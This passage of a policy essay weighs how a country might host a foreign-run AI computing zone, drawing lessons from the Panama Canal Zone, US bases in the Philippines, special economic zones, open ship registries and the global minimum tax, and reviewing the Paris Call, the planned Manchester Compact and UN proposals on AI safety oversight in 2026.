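An investor could reasonably worry that a hostile government would use "safety" as a pretext to close the site. The words "non-discriminatory" and "in good faith" let a court check for this, and the agreement could also guarantee a quick hearing after any shutdown order. The carve-out should describe what it covers rather than set a computing threshold such as 10^26 operations, because developers may later build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

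The agreement should also name the agency that may inspect the site, let it enter without notice in an emergency, and require the operator to keep records of large training runs and the customers behind them. It can protect trade secrets by restricting what inspectors may copy or disclose. If the home state also inspects the site, the two agencies could visit together, provided that neither needs the other's permission to enter.

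Publication matters most before signature, while the host can still change the text without owing anyone compensation.

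## How other foreign-run zones and regulatory havens have fared

The Ottoman and Chinese exemptions are not enough on their own to base a forecast on, because people remember them partly for having lasted. The five leases that foreign powers took on the Chinese coast in 1898 lasted for very different lengths of time. The most famous, Britain's lease of the land next to Hong Kong, ran its full 99 years, and a forecast based on it alone would overestimate how long the others lasted. Germany also had a 99-year lease, at Kiaochow, but lost the bay to Japan after 16 years. Russia lost Port Arthur to Japan after seven years, Britain gave back Weihaiwei after 32, and France gave up Kwangchowwan after 47.

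Histories can make exemptions seem to last longer than most do. Suppose governments grant 100 exemptions, of which 10 last a century and 90 lapse within 20 years. If historians write about 8 of the long-lived ones and 4 of the others, two-thirds of the exemptions they cover will have lasted a century, compared with a tenth of all exemptions. Counting the exemptions in force today also overrepresents long-lived ones. If governments grant equal numbers of 100-year and 5-year exemptions every year, there will eventually be twenty 100-year exemptions in force for every 5-year one.

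Nobody has a full list of foreign exemptions with their end dates, so nobody knows how likely one is to end. But comparing cases that ended differently can help explain what makes an exemption easier to undo.

### Perpetual rights in Panama

The United States held the Panama Canal Zone on about the firmest legal terms a foreign power could ask for. Colombia, which ruled the isthmus until 1903, had rejected a milder deal. According to the Spanish-language article *El regimen juridico del canal de panama* (1933), that deal would have given the United States a canal zone for 99 years, which it alone could choose to renew, while Colombia kept sovereignty and shared jurisdiction. Washington then backed a revolt in Panama. The new republic was 15 days old when its envoy, the Frenchman Philippe Bunau-Varilla, signed the Canal Zone treaty on 18 November 1903.

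Panama granted the United States a strip of land ten miles wide "in perpetuity", with all the powers it would have "if it were the sovereign", according to Fordham University's *Convention Between the US And Panama (Panama Canal), 1903*. In return, Panama received $10 million and, starting nine years later, $250,000 a year. Under Article XXIV, no change in Panama's government or laws could affect American rights without American consent, which amounted to a stability clause with no end date.

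American rules also applied outside the Zone. Article VII required the cities of Panama and Colón to follow American sanitary rules permanently, and let the United States enforce them if Panama did not. Panama lost control of its public health law, but the treaty did not leave a gap in health regulation, because American officials were fighting yellow fever and malaria.

The Zone lasted until 1979. In January 1964 a dispute over flying Panama's flag at an American high school in the Zone set off riots in which more than twenty Panamanians died. Panama broke off diplomatic relations, and talks on a new treaty took over a decade. President Jimmy Carter and Panama's leader, General Omar Torrijos, signed two treaties in September 1977. According to Country Studies, a Library of Congress series, Panama took over jurisdiction when the treaties came into force on 1 October 1979, though the United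 States kept jurisdiction over its own citizens for another 30 months. Panama received 64% of the Zone's land at once and the canal on 31 December 1999.

Panama did not win the Zone back by force or by reforming its courts. The historian Noel Maurer told Roos, in *Why the US Returned the Panama Canal* (2025), that by Carter's time the canal's economic importance to the United States "was almost nothing". Carter also feared that keeping the canal would damage relations across Latin America, according to the Council on Foreign Relations essay *The 1978 Panama Canal Treaties*.

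The Panama Canal treaties still passed only narrowly. In a September 1977 poll, 23% of Americans supported them and 50% opposed them. The Senate approved the first, on the canal's neutrality, by 68 votes to 32, so it would have failed if two supporters had switched sides. That treaty has no end date, and a condition the Senate attached allows either country to use military force in Panama to reopen the canal. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that his administration would be "reclaiming" the canal, but CFR noted a year later that he had done little about it.

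### Clark and the other American bases

New Clark City stands on part of the old Clark military reservation, which the United States once held under a different 99-year agreement. In March 1947, eight months after independence, the Philippines let American forces use Clark, the naval base at Subic Bay and other sites rent-free until 2046. The United States could try almost anyone for an offence committed inside a base, including a Filipino accused of robbing an American. Philippine courts kept jurisdiction over cases in which both parties were Filipino civilians and over offences against Philippine security.

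The two governments scaled back both provisions. In 1965 they rewrote the criminal clause to follow NATO's model, which gave Philippine courts the first right to try most crimes that American servicemen committed off duty. In 1966 they cut the agreement's remaining term to 25 years, so it would end in September 1991, 55 years earlier than originally agreed.

The Philippine constitution of 1987 allowed foreign military bases, troops or facilities after 1991 only under a treaty approved by the Senate, so the American bases would have to close unless the Senate approved a new one. President Corazon Aquino's government negotiated a treaty that would have kept Subic for ten more years. It needed 16 votes in favour, but on 16 September 1991 the Senate rejected it by 12 to 11. The Americans had already decided to leave Clark, which the eruption of Mount Pinatubo had buried in ash that June, and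 they left Subic in November 1992.

American forces later returned on narrower terms. A visiting-forces agreement signed in 1998 covers troops who come for exercises and other approved activities, and either government can end it on 180 days' notice. President Rodrigo Duterte gave that notice in 2020 and withdrew it the following year. A 2014 agreement lets American forces build and use facilities inside Philippine bases, and it has covered nine sites since 2023. The Philippines owns the permanent buildings, and its officials have a right to enter the sites, subject to safety and security requirements.

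Smith points out that "a chip plant is not an air base". The difference also matters legally, because the constitution's special rule covers military facilities and would probably not apply to an industrial hub. An ordinary treaty would also need two-thirds of the Senate, but the government could try to avoid that vote by calling the hub's terms a lease or an executive agreement.

### What happened to 5,000 special economic zones

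Special economic zones are the best source of a larger sample. The International Labour Organization counted 79 zones in 25 countries in 1975 and about 3,500 in 130 countries in 2006. In its most detailed census, published in 2019, UNCTAD found 5,383 zones in 147 economies and more than 500 in preparation. China had almost half of them, and the Philippines came second with 528. These figures are only roughly comparable because definitions changed. They also exclude closed zones, so they can't be used to estimate how long a typical zone survives.

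Special rules inside zones have sometimes ended and sometimes spread, even within one country. China opened Shenzhen and three other zones from 1980 and taxed foreign companies there at 15%. In 2008 it moved to a standard national rate of 25%, giving companies on the old rate five years to adjust. But it adopted another of Shenzhen's experiments nationwide. In December 1987 the city auctioned the right to use a piece of land, while the constitution still banned such transfers. Four months later China amended the constitution to allow them.

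In Ireland, low taxes spread from a special zone to the rest of the country. The zone at Shannon airport, which opened in 1959, eventually had a special tax rate of 10%. Under pressure from the European Commission, Ireland phased that rate out by the end of 2005. By then it had cut the tax on trading profits throughout the country to 12.5%, so companies leaving the special regime lost little.

Outside pressure has sometimes changed the conditions for receiving a privilege but left the privilege largely in place. World Trade Organization rules required many developing countries to end tax breaks tied to exports by the end of 2015. Costa Rica and the Dominican Republic rewrote their zone laws so that companies could get tax breaks without exporting.

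Most of these governments were changing their own law and did not face treaty claims, as Honduras did over its zones. They could remove a privilege fairly easily, but they could also extend it to everyone. A local AI developer might reasonably complain that its foreign competitor in a zone does not have to report accidents, and the government could respond by exempting the local developer too.

### Ships have to enter port

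Open ship registries accept ships whose owners live elsewhere. In 1922 the American owners of two passenger liners moved them to Panama's registry, partly so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia opened a registry in 1948 with help from Edward Stettinius, a former American secretary of state. Open registries held roughly 5% of world tonnage in 1950. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now hold about 45% between them, measured by carrying capacity.

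A ship's country of registration has the main duty to regulate it, but other countries control their own ports. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-registered tanker with an American owner, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, fourteen European maritime authorities signed an agreement in Paris to inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results.

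Inspectors check a ship against international treaties on safety, pollution and working conditions. If they find serious faults, they can detain it until the owner fixes them, and a ship with repeated detentions can lose access to every port in the group. Ships from registries with poor records face more inspections. The Paris group now carries out about 17,000 inspections a year and detains around 4% of the ships.

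A shipowner can't escape these standards by registering in a country that has not joined the treaties, because the main treaties require port authorities to give such ships "no more favourable treatment" than any others. The most-favoured-nation clauses in China's treaties spread the best privilege any power had obtained, whereas this principle applies the common standard even to ships from countries that never accepted it.

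Open registries have survived port inspections and still offer low taxes and cheap crews. Inspectors also miss ships that avoid their ports. Many of the old tankers carrying Russian oil since 2022 have stayed away from European ports and have changed flags repeatedly or sailed under false ones.

A model trained in a lightly regulated zone and then sold in Europe is roughly like a Liberian-flagged tanker arriving at Rotterdam, where local officials can inspect it. A model that its developer keeps for internal use never has to face such an inspection. Even when a model is sold in Europe, regulators may learn less than port inspectors do, because an inspector can examine a ship's engine, while testing a finished model may reveal little about what happened during training.

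### A tax that other countries can collect

More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a haven taxes such a group's profits at 5%, it can collect the other 10 percentage points itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country hasn't adopted the rule, other countries where the group operates can.

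Other governments can top up the tax on a multinational's profits in a haven without the haven's consent, so a haven that refuses to raise its own tax may just lose the revenue to them. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced a 15% tax on the profits of large multinationals in 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Bahrain introduced top-up taxes the same year.

The system has large exceptions, though. In January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt groups with American parents from top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned outside their own borders, because the United States has its own minimum taxes. A host country can still charge its own top-up tax on the profits these groups earn there. The system also excludes most international shipping income.

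Companies can also exclude a share of their payroll and physical assets, which helps data centres in particular. For 2026 the rate for assets is 7.4%. Suppose a site has $10 billion of buildings and machines, makes a profit of $1 billion and pays no tax in its zone. Leaving payroll aside, the top-up tax would be:

$$0.15 \times (1{,}000 - 0.074 \times 10{,}000) = 39 \text{ million dollars}$$

Without the exclusion it would be $150 million. So a zone can still offer most of the benefit of a tax holiday to a company that fills it with expensive chips.

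### Who pays for the exemption

| Regime | Term at the start | Outcome | What other states could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama Canal Zone | Perpetual | Zone ended in 1979; canal returned in 1999 | Mainly diplomatic pressure |
| American bases in the Philippines | 99 years | Agreement ended in 1991; narrower access since | Little |
| Special economic zones | Set by the host's law | Many more zones; some privileges ended, others went national | Charge tariffs; challenge export subsidies |
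| Open ship registries | No fixed end | Share of world tonnage grew | Inspect, detain or ban ships |
| Low-tax havens | No fixed end | Large groups face a 15% minimum, with exceptions | Collect the missing tax |

The original term was a poor guide to how long these regimes lasted. Panama and the Philippines both ended theirs early, and in both countries many voters saw the foreign presence as an insult to national sovereignty. The United States had also come to value the sites less, or at least Clark Air Base after Mount Pinatubo erupted. A fixed end date also helped the Philippines, because the bases' supporters had to win a vote to keep them beyond it.

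Liberia has no comparable reason to close its ship registry. It earns fees from the ships, and any oil they spill is more likely to reach another country's beaches. Political pressure inside the host country therefore does little to end this kind of haven, so other countries have to act themselves.

If an AI zone displaces farmers, uses scarce water and employs few people, local opposition may grow as it did in Panama. But if the main danger is a cyberattack on hospitals abroad, the host's voters may notice only the tax revenue. The countries at risk would then need some way to inspect or exclude what the zone produced.

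### Joint action on AI in late 2026

The Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, is the most developed of the recent international declarations on AI safety. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) listed six states and ten companies as the first signatories and left the call open to others. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 leaders of states and governments had signed.

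A slightly later text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list, and "verification" to the areas needing urgent results. Bahrain, whose cloud law puts foreign customers' data under foreign law, appears on both lists.

Developers that sign promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting models down, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise therefore applies before a model is sold. They promise to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories "recognize the value" of stronger arrangements for reporting accidents, but they set no deadline for reports and name no office to receive them.

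They also commit to safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. In a zone under foreign law, it would be unclear whether that meant the host's authorities or the home state's. The declaration neither obliges a host to admit inspectors nor stops it from exempting a site.

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared risk limits, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the talks, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

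Britain wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a compact under which humans would stay in control of AI, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how developers managed those risks. It would also try to keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. The government's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

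The plan is still an outline, so it requires nothing of anyone. Quick incident reports and outside checks would be useful in a zone if the final text specified who received the reports and whether the experts could enter the site. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Both countries and Saudi Arabia belong to the G20, but the Philippines, Israel and the Emirates do not. Britain has put international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it cannot yet offer a domestic law as a model.

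The United Nations appeal would reach the most countries. António Guterres, the secretary-general, warned in September of "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked governments to begin talks on a common framework. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted it within a year and also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

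Guterres cannot force any government to negotiate, and he leaves office at the end of December. But if governments did agree on common tests, they would have something like the treaties that port inspectors use.

In a message to the Barbados summit, Macron suggested enforcing such standards by making access to markets conditional on accepting the Paris Call's principles. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted buyers to be able to cut off a model themselves in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale".

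A group of countries with large markets could adopt Macron's condition without the host country's consent, much as European port authorities inspected Liberian ships. They would first have to replace the declaration's loose principles with tests that a model could fail. They could also require a company to report on its unreleased models before selling any others, which would give them some control over systems that never leave the zone.
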